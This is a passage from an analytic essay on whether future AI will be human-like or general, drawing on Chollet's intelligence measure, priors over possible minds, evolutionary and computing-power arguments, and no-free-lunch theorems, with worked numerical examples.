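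He thinks skill alone is a bad measure because developers can produce it by writing the solution into the program or by supplying enough training data to cover nearly every situation. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When the company let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. The system had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

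Chollet's formula for intelligence over a range of tasks is

I = the average over tasks of ω θ Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E), summed over curricula C.

A curriculum is a course of training that brings the system up to θ, the skill level that counts as solving the task, and Pr(C) is its probability. The weight ω is the value that the person doing the measuring places on that skill. GD, P and E all concern the shortest program that solves the task. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of that program that the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training would not provide even together. P is the share that the system contained before training. E is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured on the same scale.

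Suppose two systems reach the same skill on one task, each through a single curriculum that is certain to occur. If ωθ is 1, and GD is 0.6 and P is 0.1 for both, a quick learner that needs experience of 0.3 scores 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and a slow learner that needs 1.1 scores 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. By this definition, the quick learner is three times as intelligent on this task, even though both end up equally skilled. Nobody can calculate these numbers for real systems, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for research, and he designed a set of puzzles called ARC as a practical test in the same spirit.

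Comparing a person with AlphaGo is odd under this definition, because a person is a learner and the finished AlphaGo is the product of a learning process. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the engineers who wrote it, and says the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. People confuse skill with intelligence because in humans they go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have learned many other things instead. A machine's skill doesn't support that inference, since Chollet sees "no clear path from the specific to the general".

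Machine learning complicates this comparison, because a training procedure found AlphaGo's moves rather than its engineers writing them. A version of the same procedure later produced specialists in chess and shogi. A fair comparison would therefore be between a person and the training procedure. The procedure is still much narrower than a person, since people had to choose each game and program its rules, but the gap is smaller than the one between a person and the finished program.

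ω is the same kind of weight that made it hard to rank AlphaGo against a human. Chollet says that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective". His definition gives a principled way to score a learner on each task, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

### Why Chollet measures against humans

Chollet chooses human tasks, though he doesn't think human intelligence is universal. He compares it to physical fitness. A very fit person can swim across a lake or climb Everest, feats far beyond the savanna life that shaped human bodies, but would die on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They are good at fitting flat shapes together, worse with solid ones, and effectively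 helpless in four dimensions.

He argues that if no intelligence is universal, anyone measuring intelligence has to specify the range of tasks being measured. The only range people can currently "meaningfully approach and assess" is the one relevant to humans, so he calls a human frame of reference necessary. He also argues that a fair test should assume only the knowledge humans seem to be born with, such as the expectation that objects don't vanish.

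This is an argument about measurement, and a system can be measured against humans without resembling them. Chollet says explicitly that very different intelligences could exist and have value, and that future systems may learn more efficiently than humans or over a broader range. He recommends that researchers develop a human-like form of intelligence, but again because they need a target they can assess. His argument doesn't show that human-like systems are more likely than others or more useful. His sense of "human-like" is also looser than a match to the human capability profile. A machine that learned every human task a hundred times faster than any person would score very well on his measure despite being very unlike a person.

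Even the claim of necessity may be too strong. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his human benchmark because systems can surpass people without imitating them, for example by playing against themselves. Protein structure prediction supports their objection, because people can't do it well unaided but can check AlphaFold's predictions against laboratory measurements. So a useful test needs tasks that people care about and can check, which is a larger set than the tasks people can do.

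### Objections to the asymmetry

Most human adults could not build AlphaGo. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a remark from the time of the Seoul match that Lee Sedol had the support of a cup of coffee, while AlphaGo had 200 engineers. (Brundage's figure of 15 to 20 was for the research team.) Brooks meant this as a criticism of AlphaGo, which needed people to find it processors, restart it and place its stones on the board. But it also counts against step 2. A group of specialists built AlphaGo using over a thousand processors, decades of published research and millions of positions from other people's games, and one machine with an ordinary adult's abilities would have had little chance of doing the same.

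Step 2 therefore has to be about many such machines, with access to existing human knowledge and a lot of hardware. Byrnes expects an AI to be able to copy itself, which would provide enough machines, though copies of one mediocre engineer might still be a mediocre team. Using an existing specialist also takes far less ability than inventing one. The revised argument supports a weaker conclusion, but the asymmetry remains, because a thousand copies of AlphaGo with access to all the world's research could still only play Go.

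Building also takes time. Byrnes gives von Neumann 30 years, and a human-like AI that has to play AlphaGo tomorrow will lose. Even with a copy of AlphaGo, it needs AlphaGo's computing power on top of its own. The ability to build is worth less when people can foresee what they will need. Torres Montoya points out that a system with good ready-made solutions for every situation it will meet doesn't need intelligence, and will do better than an intelligent system that knows only part of its environment. If Go is the only task the system will ever have, generality is a waste of money. As tasks become more numerous and unpredictable, specialized systems will more often be unavailable.

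The asymmetry shows that a world with narrow systems and no builders would be stuck, but our world already has billions of general intelligences, and people can go on being the builders. Shevlin and colleagues suggest that humans equipped with specialised AI may be part of the first "artificial" general intelligences, and they point out that even pen and paper extended human memory. The case for an *artificial* builder therefore also requires that it be cheaper, faster or more plentiful than human ones. That may well be true, but it is a separate claim, and it becomes more plausible the less the machine is limited to human speed and numbers.

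Finally, the argument does not support making AI human-like for its own sake. A human-like AI that acquired AlphaGo would no longer have a human-like profile of abilities. Being bad at long division or able to climb trees did not help anyone build AlphaGo. Its builders needed to be able to understand a problem, notice what they didn't know, find it out, and design and test a solution. Every step of the argument would also hold for a machine that had these abilities but could not recognise a face or follow a joke. Byrnes's own imagined AI thinks a hundred times faster than von Neumann, and he says it would not have human inclinations such as friendship or laziness unless its designers put them in. Evolution does not resemble a human mind at all, yet it produced human brains, which are better builders than anything DeepMind has made.

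## What prior to place on possible AI designs

If machines quite unlike people could also build tools, someone who expects AI to turn out human-like needs a reason to favor that design. One objection is that developers could build an enormous number of different systems, and only a tiny share of them would have roughly a human's mix of strengths. By this argument, human-like AI should get a tiny prior, which is the probability someone assigns before looking at the evidence in question.

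### The space of possible minds

The computer scientist Aaron Sloman wrote about the space of possible minds in a 1984 paper, which the science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman observed that minds differ between adults and infants, people and chimpanzees, and animals and machines, and that even identical computers differ when they run different programs. He therefore rejected a single major boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected researchers to find a space with many internal divisions and "not two but many extremes", with thermostats among the simplest cases. He mapped this space by listing what each sort of mind can and can't do, which is close to comparing capability profiles.

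Later writers defined the space more broadly. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes the minds of extraterrestrials and of creatures that could have evolved but never did. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave the idea its best-known form in 2008. He considered only minds whose specifications fit in a trillion bits, which still leaves about two to the power of a trillion minds. A claim that *all* minds do something therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that *at least one* does has that many chances to be true. On his map of possible minds, all of humanity fits into a tiny dot, and two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

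None of this yields a probability. Sloman wanted a classification, and Yudkowsky was warning people not to predict a machine's behaviour by imagining what they would do in its place. Getting from "most possible minds are unlike ours" to "a human-like AI is improbable" requires the further assumption that all the designs are equally likely. This assumption relies on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Infinitely many designs can't all have the same probability, because the total would exceed 1 if that probability were positive and would be 0 if it were zero. Applying the principle therefore requires sorting the designs into a finite number of groups, and the answer depends on how they are grouped.

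### Counting profiles of 20 abilities

Suppose a system has 20 abilities and each is below, at or above human level. There are then 3^20 possible profiles, or about 3.5 billion. If all of them are equally likely, the chance that a system is exactly at human level in everything is about 1 in 3.5 billion. The chance that it is *at least* at human level in everything is (2/3)^20, or about 1 in 3,300. So even on this crude count, a system is about a million times as likely to be at least human-level in everything as to be exactly human-level in everything.

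Counting profiles makes AlphaGo as unlikely as a human-like AI. If Go is one of the 20 abilities, AlphaGo's profile is "above" for Go and "below" for the other 19, which is also just one profile out of 3.5 billion. All the profiles with one superhuman ability and 19 subhuman ones together make up only 1 in 174 million. Yet AI researchers have repeatedly built systems like that, and someone relying on counting would have considered each one extremely unlikely.

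The prior puts 99.94% of the probability on uneven systems, which are better than humans at something and worse at something else. This fits AI so far, including AlphaGo and today's language models, but the category is so varied that a forecaster learns little from it.

The numbers also depend enormously on how the space is divided. Suppose a single underlying factor sets all 20 abilities, so that they rise and fall together. Then only three profiles are possible, and the principle of indifference gives a human-like system a probability of 1/3. The middle row below shows the case of four separate factors, each setting five abilities.

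| Independent factors | At human level in all 20 | At least at human level in all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 3,300 |
| 4 | 1 in 81 | about 1 in 5 |
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |

The chance also depends on how strictly "human-like" is defined. An AI could reasonably count as human-like even if a few of its abilities differ from a human's. Assuming 20 independent factors, requiring a match on at least 15 instead of all 20 raises the chance from 1 in 3.5 billion to about 1 in 6,000.

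A person who is unsure how many factors there are should average over the possibilities. If they give a 10% chance to one factor and a 90% chance to 20 independent ones, their probability for an exactly human profile is a tenth of 1/3, or about 3.3%, plus a negligible amount from the other case. That is more than 100 million times the probability they would get if they were certain of 20 independent factors. The result depends almost entirely on how likely they think it is that abilities move together. Counting designs can't settle that, because it is a question about how minds and machines work.

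### Privileging the hypothesis

The counting argument is easier to defend as a rule about evidence. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a murder in a town of a million people, with no fingerprints or witnesses. A detective suggests that the police consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it. The detective has no reason to choose Mortimer over anyone else in town, so even asking colleagues to spend time on him is a mistake, which Yudkowsky calls privileging the hypothesis.

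He argues that most of the work of finding the truth lies in narrowing many possibilities to a few. Suppose one box in a billion contains a diamond, and each bit of evidence halves the number of boxes it could be in. Narrowing a billion boxes to ten takes 27 bits, and another four are enough to make one of those ten more likely than not to hold the diamond. So someone who starts by asking whether the diamond is in a particular box has skipped most of the work. In the example with 20 independent abilities, narrowing 3.5 billion profiles to ten would take about 28 bits.

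The murder story also contains a subtler mistake. Three detectives each name a personal enemy, and of the three suspects, only Mortimer has brown hair. When a witness reports seeing a brown-haired person leave the scene, the police conclude that Mortimer did it, although thousands of other residents have brown hair too. Forecasters can make the same mistake about AI. A language model translating a poem or passing a law exam is evidence that broad systems are possible, but those include many very uneven systems as well as human-like ones. A forecaster who considers only a chess computer and an artificial person will count all of that evidence in favor of the artificial person.

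Whether people who expect human-like AI are singling it out without good reason depends on their evidence. If they argue only that nobody has ruled it out, their case is no better than the detective's case against Mortimer. But the human profile was not chosen arbitrarily, since several billion working examples exist. A detective also has reasons not to pursue an improbable suspect that don't carry over to AI research, because police time is scarce and suspicion harms an innocent man. A company or government may sensibly study an improbable design if building it would have large consequences. Those consequences can justify attention, but they don't make the design more likely.

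Some people would give simpler hypotheses a higher prior, and Yudkowsky endorses a version of this in his essay when he asks for more evidence for more complicated claims. Such a prior favors general intelligence more than human-like intelligence, because "good at everything" is a short description, while one that began "good at faces, conversation and throwing, poor at long division, hopeless in four dimensions" would have to go on for many pages. "Like a human" sounds short only because the listener already knows what humans are like.

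### What developers are likely to find

The share of possible AI designs that resemble people is very weak evidence of how likely developers are to build a human-like one, because developers have reasons for what they build. Strong Go players also choose their moves for reasons, so nobody who knows the game would give every legal move the same probability, and AlphaGo's policy network could often predict a human's move.

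On the forum LessWrong, MinibearRex (2012) opened a thread on Yudkowsky's essay, *The Design Space of Minds in General*, and a commenter called stcredzero drew the distinction there. Possible AIs vastly outnumber human minds, but the set that matters for a forecast is the AIs that a civilisation like ours could find in the near future. To estimate what is in that smaller set, a forecaster can go through the methods that developers might use:

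P(human-like) = Σ P(m) × P(human-like | m), summed over methods m.

Estimating the probability that a future general AI will be human-like does not require knowing the number of possible designs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance the AI will be a detailed copy of a human brain and a 98% chance that developers will train it instead. If a brain copy would be human-like 90% of the time and a trained system 5% of the time, the total probability is 0.018 + 0.049, or about 7%. Brain copying accounts for more than a quarter of that total, even though it has only a 2% chance of being used.

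Training data come mostly from people, which is one of several reasons the search for AI favours human-like results. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and language models learn from human writing, so these systems pick up human concepts and many human habits. But this effect is weaker than it looks, because AlphaZero needed no human games, and learning from many people's writing doesn't give a model the same abilities as one person. Language models can know more law, medicine and Portuguese than any single person, while text contains little of what people do without writing it down, such as keeping their balance.

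Developers also copy what they know. They took the idea of a neural network from nerve cells, and they mostly choose tasks that people already do, partly because customers pay for those tasks. But Sloman thinks the copying is superficial. He told Ball that current AI makes progress by adding memory, speed and training data, with little understanding or replication of natural intelligence. He would rather researchers studied how cognition evolved in squirrels, weaver birds and elephants as well as in people. If he is right about the field, familiarity with human minds influences which tasks developers pick much more than how their systems perform them.

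The remaining consideration is that the human brain proves that matter can be arranged to produce human abilities. For most of AI's history, it was the only proof that broad intelligence was possible, and it still matters for abilities that no machine has matched. But AlphaGo and language models now show that other profiles of abilities are possible too, and they have the advantage that people know how to build them.

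### The argument from evolution

Many writers have tried to infer more from the brain's existence than that human-level intelligence is possible. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people probably can produce human-level AI too, and therefore probably will before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

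Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this reasoning. The argument needs the premise that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. That premise does not follow from the fact that evolution produced it on Earth, the one planet we have examined closely, because every civilisation that evolved will observe that its own evolution succeeded, however unlikely the success was. Even if only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 ever developed human-level intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, because observers can only see outcomes that are compatible with their own existence.

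How much the effect matters depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. In an imaginary universe with a million life-bearing planets, suppose intelligence evolves on half of them if it is easy to evolve, and on only one if it is hard. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings. Every intelligent being would find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether that was easy or hard, so our existence does not help us decide between the two. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Easy evolution produces 500,000 times as many civilisations in this example, so the odds that intelligence is easy rather than hard to evolve rise by a factor of 500,000.

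With the figure of one planet in 10^1000, the Self-Indication Assumption favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000, which would outweigh any biological evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no observation, so they also ask what we can infer from the biological record if only the Self-Sampling Assumption holds.

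Animals outside our own line of descent provide evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants developed impressive abilities along other branches. Human observers would have existed without any of these animals, so the selection effect does not account for their abilities. They therefore suggest that evolving fairly clever brains from simple nervous systems is not extraordinarily hard. They do not show the same for human-level intelligence, because no other surviving lineage has reached it. They also do not rule out that the nervous system itself was unlikely to evolve, since all these animals inherited one from the same ancestor.

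The timing of evolution provides another check. Call an evolutionary change a hard step if, on average, it would take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing n such steps in sequence within a time t is proportional to t^n. So among planets that complete all of them within their habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is

(t/T)^n.

Human intelligence appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, with roughly a billion years left. If intelligence required seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that produced it would have done so this early, a figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. The share falls to about 1% with 20 steps and about 2 in 10 billion with 100. A long chain of hard steps is therefore unlikely, but a short one remains plausible. Because the formula depends only on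 the number of hard steps, each step in a short chain could still have been almost impossibly improbable.

Some people hope to repeat evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated that simulating 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution, within one year of computing, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste, for instance by selecting only for intelligence and not for resistance to parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

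They concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it. The argument therefore gives some support to the view that people can build a machine with human-level abilities, though not to the view that the machine will be human-like, and they don't claim otherwise. By human-level AI they mean systems that match *or exceed* people in virtually all domains. They considered a uniformly human-level machine unlikely unless someone closely emulated a human brain, because software was already superhuman in many fields.

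### The brain as a yardstick for computing power

Even someone who expects AI to be unlike a brain might use the brain to estimate how much computing power AI needs. The most influential attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The report forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

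For each future year, her method compares the computation required to train a transformative model with the computation available. It estimates the required amount for 2020 algorithms, then adjusts for later improvements in algorithms. The available amount is the computation a dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars somebody is willing to spend. The chance that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the chance that the available amount is at least as large as the required amount.

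The requirement was difficult to estimate because nobody had trained such a model. Cotra used biology to get a range of estimates, which she called biological anchors. One started from the computation a human brain performs as a child grows up, and another from all the computation animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, she divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

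In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander gives the report's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalls that her own estimate in 2020 was roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called this kind of forecast a trick that never works. In the first of the paper's imaginary conversations, set in 1988, an eight-year-old Yudkowsky with his adult opinions confronts Moravec, who had projected that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky accepts that the brain shows AI to be possible eventually, but denies that it can be used to predict when, because a brain and an AI may use computation in such different ways that how much one needs is almost no guide to how much the other needs. Similarly, measuring how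 much a pigeon eats would not have helped anyone predict the date of the first aeroplane.

A defender of the anchors can reply that they were meant to bound the answer, and that a range spanning many orders of magnitude already allows for a lot of ignorance about design. This is a reasonable defence of the upper end, since it would be surprising if developers could use as much computation as evolution did and still find nothing that worked. It is a weaker defence of the median, which depends on how someone spreads probability between the anchors, and biology doesn't determine that.

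The record since 2020 partly supports both sides. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits the report with foreseeing that larger training runs would drive progress and with predicting the current AI boom. He also thinks its date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and says most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The report's successes came from its focus on computing power, which doesn't require a comparison with brains. The error in the date fits Yudkowsky's objection, but a single forecast that now looks a decade or two too late is a weak test of it.

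Neither of them was forecasting a human-like machine. Cotra compared only the amount of computation with a brain's and left open what the resulting system would be like. Reading "as much computation as a human brain" as "a mind like a human's" adds an assumption that her method doesn't require.

### Updating on decades of narrow success

The history of AI is also evidence about which designs developers find. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out that the field had thought in terms of general intelligence from the start and had been repeatedly disappointed. Separate systems had mastered chess, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and driven cars through traffic, but each could do little else. He argued that anyone who gave a probability in 1956 that general intelligence was feasible should have lowered it since.

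He used "feasibility" to mean more than possibility. He questioned whether a general intelligence would be formidable in many domains, and whether building one and letting it specialise is a good way to reach a goal in any single domain. He illustrated the doubt with three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100, and took a system's power to be the product of its three scores. In his example, systems scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided system provides the most power for the same effort, even though multiplying the scores penalises weakness. He also supposed that combining a (100, 5, 5) system with a (5, 100, 5) one would produce only (21, 21, 5), because different kinds of intelligence are hard to connect. The combined system has a power of 2,205, less than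 either of its parts.

Armstrong chose these efforts and scores to show that such a world is conceivable, and he offered no evidence that we live in it. He remained convinced that general intelligence is possible and deserves the most worry. In the comments, Wei Dai asked why, if specialists achieve so much more for the same effort, evolution didn't fill the world with species specialised for each niche that humans have learned to occupy. People took up chemical engineering and programming with a brain that evolved for neither. Armstrong replied that most animals *are* extremely specialised and that humans score poorly as general intelligences on any measure not modelled on humans. He granted that a minimum of understanding and planning achieves a lot, which is quite a large concession because human success at so many new tasks is what is hardest to explain on his argument.

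An example with invented numbers shows how the history of AI should affect someone's opinion. A researcher in 1956 considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under "one general method", a single approach can produce ability across many domains. Under "many separate methods", each domain needs its own. Over the following decades, progress is almost entirely narrow. If this is twice as likely under "many separate methods", the odds on "one general method" go from 1:1 to 1:2, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Developers then use one training method to make broad systems such as language models. If this is three times as likely under "one general method", the odds become 3:2 and its probability rises to 3/5.

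So Armstrong's advice to lower the prior was reasonable in 2014, even if later evidence outweighs it. It is harder to say how far the probability should have fallen. If a general method needs far more computing power than anyone had before about 2015, then narrow progress was likely under both hypotheses, so it was barely evidence for either. In that case the probability stays at 1/2 until the broad systems appear, and then rises to 0.75.

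Treating every decade as separate evidence would be a mistake in the other direction, because the decades are not independent. If weak computers explain the narrowness of AI in the 1970s, they also explain much of it in the 1980s. Counting six decades at 2:1 each would push the probability of "one general method" down to 1/65, and the later evidence would bring it back only to about 4%.

A narrow success does not clearly support one hypothesis over another. AlphaGo could only play Go, but its designers used a method that worked on other games too, as Brundage noted at the time. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) describes another possibility, in which broad AI emerges when people combine many pieces of narrow work in the right way. Armstrong had considered such networks of specialist systems and doubted that the parts would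 connect well. If they do, decades of narrow progress were partly progress towards a general system, even if no general method exists.

The 0.6 in the example is also a probability about methods, and a general method need not produce a human-like system. If someone thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, their probability for human-like AI by that route is 0.06. The "many separate methods" hypothesis adds very little to this probability, since developers working on each domain separately would have to stop at about human level in every domain.

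## Whether generality must cost performance, in theory

Even if one method can produce broad systems, they might be worse at each task than systems built for that task alone. *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, a post on Scientific American's blog network, drew this lesson from AlphaGo in the week the Seoul match ended. It argued that when two otherwise equal devices compete, the more streamlined one wins, and that humans are good at too many things to be the best at any of them. A handaxe digs up roots better than a bare hand but can't hold a spear. A hoe digs better still but is worse than a handaxe at cutting wood. The post applied this argument only to goals that people can specify clearly and precisely.

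This trade-off applies to stone tools because a stone can't change shape between jobs. A computer can load a different program, so breadth must instead use up something else, such as memory or training time. The condition "otherwise equal" also matters a great deal, because real systems differ in how much money, data and computation were used to build them.

The post also contains a better argument, which is that results for a fixed goal improve as designers get more options to choose from. The deepest anyone has swum unaided is 331 feet. Fins, weights and inflatable bags take divers to 702 feet, and people in machines have reached the deepest point of the sea, almost 7 miles down. Requiring a Go program to also hold a conversation takes options away, so the best Go player among conversational systems can't be better than the best Go player of any kind.

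That much is true of any task, but it allows a general system to perform as well as a specialized one. A phone's calculator multiplies as accurately as a pocket calculator, although the phone does many other things. It also concerns the best systems that could exist, which developers may not find. To show that generality *must* reduce performance, someone has to show that the extra abilities use up or disturb something the original task needs.

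### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which Hassabis also mentioned in his dispute with LeCun. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved it for search problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route. A problem f gives a cost to each of a finite number of candidate solutions. An algorithm a tries new candidates one at a time, using the costs it has seen so far to choose the next. After m tries it has a list of costs, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

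Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over all possible problems f.

If every possible problem is equally likely, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given list of scores, so all algorithms perform equally well on average. A method that moves towards better scores does no better, on average, than one that moves away from them or picks at random. If it beats random search on some problems, it must do worse on average across the rest.

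A related theorem covers learning from labelled examples. Suppose a program has been trained on some examples and must answer yes or no in two new cases. The table shows how many answers each of two opposite rules gets right for each of the four possible pairs of correct answers.

| True labels | Chance if all are equally likely | Chance if "no, no" is common | Score for predicting "no, no" | Score for predicting "yes, yes" |
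|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | 0.25 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| no, yes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes, yes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average score | | | 1 or 1.6 | 1 or 0.4 |

When all four labellings are equally likely, every rule gets one answer right on average, however it uses the earlier examples. Each rule gets two right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and none right under the remaining one. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states the general result that, for any given level of error, every learning algorithm has that error in the same number of possible situations.

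The result changes when "no, no" has a probability of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each. Predicting "no, no" now gets 2 × 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6 answers right on average, and predicting the opposite gets 0.4. Wolpert and Macready describe the general case in the same way, as a sum of products:

P(d | m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, a) P(f), summed over all possible problems f.

An algorithm does well overall if it tends to produce good results on problems with a high probability P(f). They call this being "aligned" with the problems.

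Under the no free lunch theorem, specialists have no advantage over generalists. Averaged over all possible problems, the procedure that trained AlphaGo would do no better than guessing, and neither would any procedure for training a broad system. When a specialist does better, it is because it suits its problems. But a broad system can suit them too, and the theorem doesn't rule out one system suiting all the problems people care about.

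### What real problems have in common

Wolpert and Macready accept that, in practice, some problems are more likely than others, but warn that regularities don't help someone who doesn't know what they are. If one of the four labellings has a probability of 0.7 but nobody knows which, every rule again averages one right answer.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, identify simplicity as a regularity that many real problems share. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million repetitions of "no" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Nearly all random data have high complexity. The chance that a random string of bits can be compressed by at least k bits is at most 2^(1−k), which is below 1 in 500,000 for 20 bits.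 Treating all problems as equally likely therefore means assuming a world of almost pure noise, in which nobody could learn anything.

One test of whether real data differ from random data used trained neural networks to compress the labels in collections of tables and images. A network that gives the correct yes/no label a probability of 0.9 lets a coding program store that label in about 0.15 bits instead of 1. Even counting the size of the network, the labels in most of the collections compressed to well below their original size, which would almost never happen with random labels.

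They then tested an image-recognition network on data it was not designed for. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained the network on the pictures. Such networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, but in these pictures being neighbours meant nothing. The network still predicted well, and its bias towards simple patterns accounted for nearly all of its success.

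This shows that one learner can be useful in unrelated domains, but not that it performs as well in each as a learner designed for it, and an image network would be an unusual choice for predicting airline delays. But a general system can also contain several methods and choose among them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picked the best, there would be a more than 99% chance that its measured error rate was within 3.4 percentage points of its true one. They call the procedure impractical because someone would have to train all those models, but choosing among them would not be the obstacle.

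The theorem is also about learning methods, while the claim about specialists is usually about finished systems. One method could suit every problem people care about and still produce better results when developers train it on one problem at a time.

### Limited resources and interference

Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on all problems being equally likely. Any developer has finite energy, computation and model capacity. A system that spreads these over many tasks has less for each, and the share for each approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit.

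Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the computation spent on a task cuts the error rate by 5%, and that the tasks have nothing in common. A general system that splits its budget evenly over 16 tasks is four doublings behind a specialist with the same total budget, so the specialist's error rate is about 19% lower (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81). If the general system has 16 times the specialist's budget, perhaps because it serves 16 markets, the difference disappears. The argument is decisive against a system that must do everything, but its force against a system with a human's range depends on budgets and on how quickly extra computation stops helping.

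Tasks can also interfere with one another during training, which is called negative transfer, for example when two tasks pull the same parameter in opposite directions. Suppose a system has one parameter x, its error on task A is (x − 1)², and its error on task B is (x + 1)². A specialist in A sets x to 1 and a specialist in B sets it to −1, so neither makes any error. A system that minimises the sum of the two errors sets x to 0 and has an error of 1 on each task. With a second parameter, it could use one for each task and match both specialists. This interference comes from sharing too little capacity, so it matters less in larger models, although they cost more.

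Much of what people mean by "doing anything" is planning, or choosing a series of actions to reach a goal. Goldfeder and colleagues cite proofs that even simple formal versions of planning are intractable in the worst case, meaning that the computation needed grows far too fast as the problems get bigger. They grant that planning is often possible in practice. A specialist can avoid the worst cases by handling only environments with a convenient structure. A general planner could use the same structure whenever it recognised it, so the proofs rule out a planner that handles every environment efficiently, but not one that matches specialists on their own problems.

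Finally, they point to large models that route each query to a subset of their parameters, so that different parts do different work. They regard this as specialisation inside an apparently general system. They predict that an AI trained on both protein folding and laundry folding will do worse at protein folding than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts internally.

That exception makes the prediction hard to test, because if a broad system matched the specialist, someone could always attribute the match to specialisation inside it. Anyone who allows the exception also concedes most of what a defender of general systems wants, because a system is general if it can do a wide range of tasks, however its parts are arranged. If routing removes the interference, the remaining disadvantage of generality is a bigger model to store and train, and the user need not see any loss of performance.

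### When learning other tasks helps

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, an effect called positive transfer. For instance, a system learning to translate Portuguese may benefit from Spanish texts because the two languages share much of their vocabulary and grammar.

Learning from other tasks helps most when data for the main task are scarce. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) favours specialised systems but describes some of the best statistical evidence against that position. A film recommendation service does much better for each user if it also learns from the choices of people with similar tastes. Someone who has rated only three films has given it very little else to go on.

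They also cite Stein's paradox. Suppose a statistician has one noisy measurement of each of ten unrelated quantities, with a noise variance of 1. Using each measurement as it stands gives an expected total squared error of 10. A standard alternative multiplies every measurement by

1 − (k − 2) / S,

where k is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared measurements. If S is 40, the factor is 1 − 8/40, or 0.8, and every estimate moves 20% closer to zero. Whatever the true values are, the expected total error of this method is below 10, and a similar method works for any number of quantities from three upwards.

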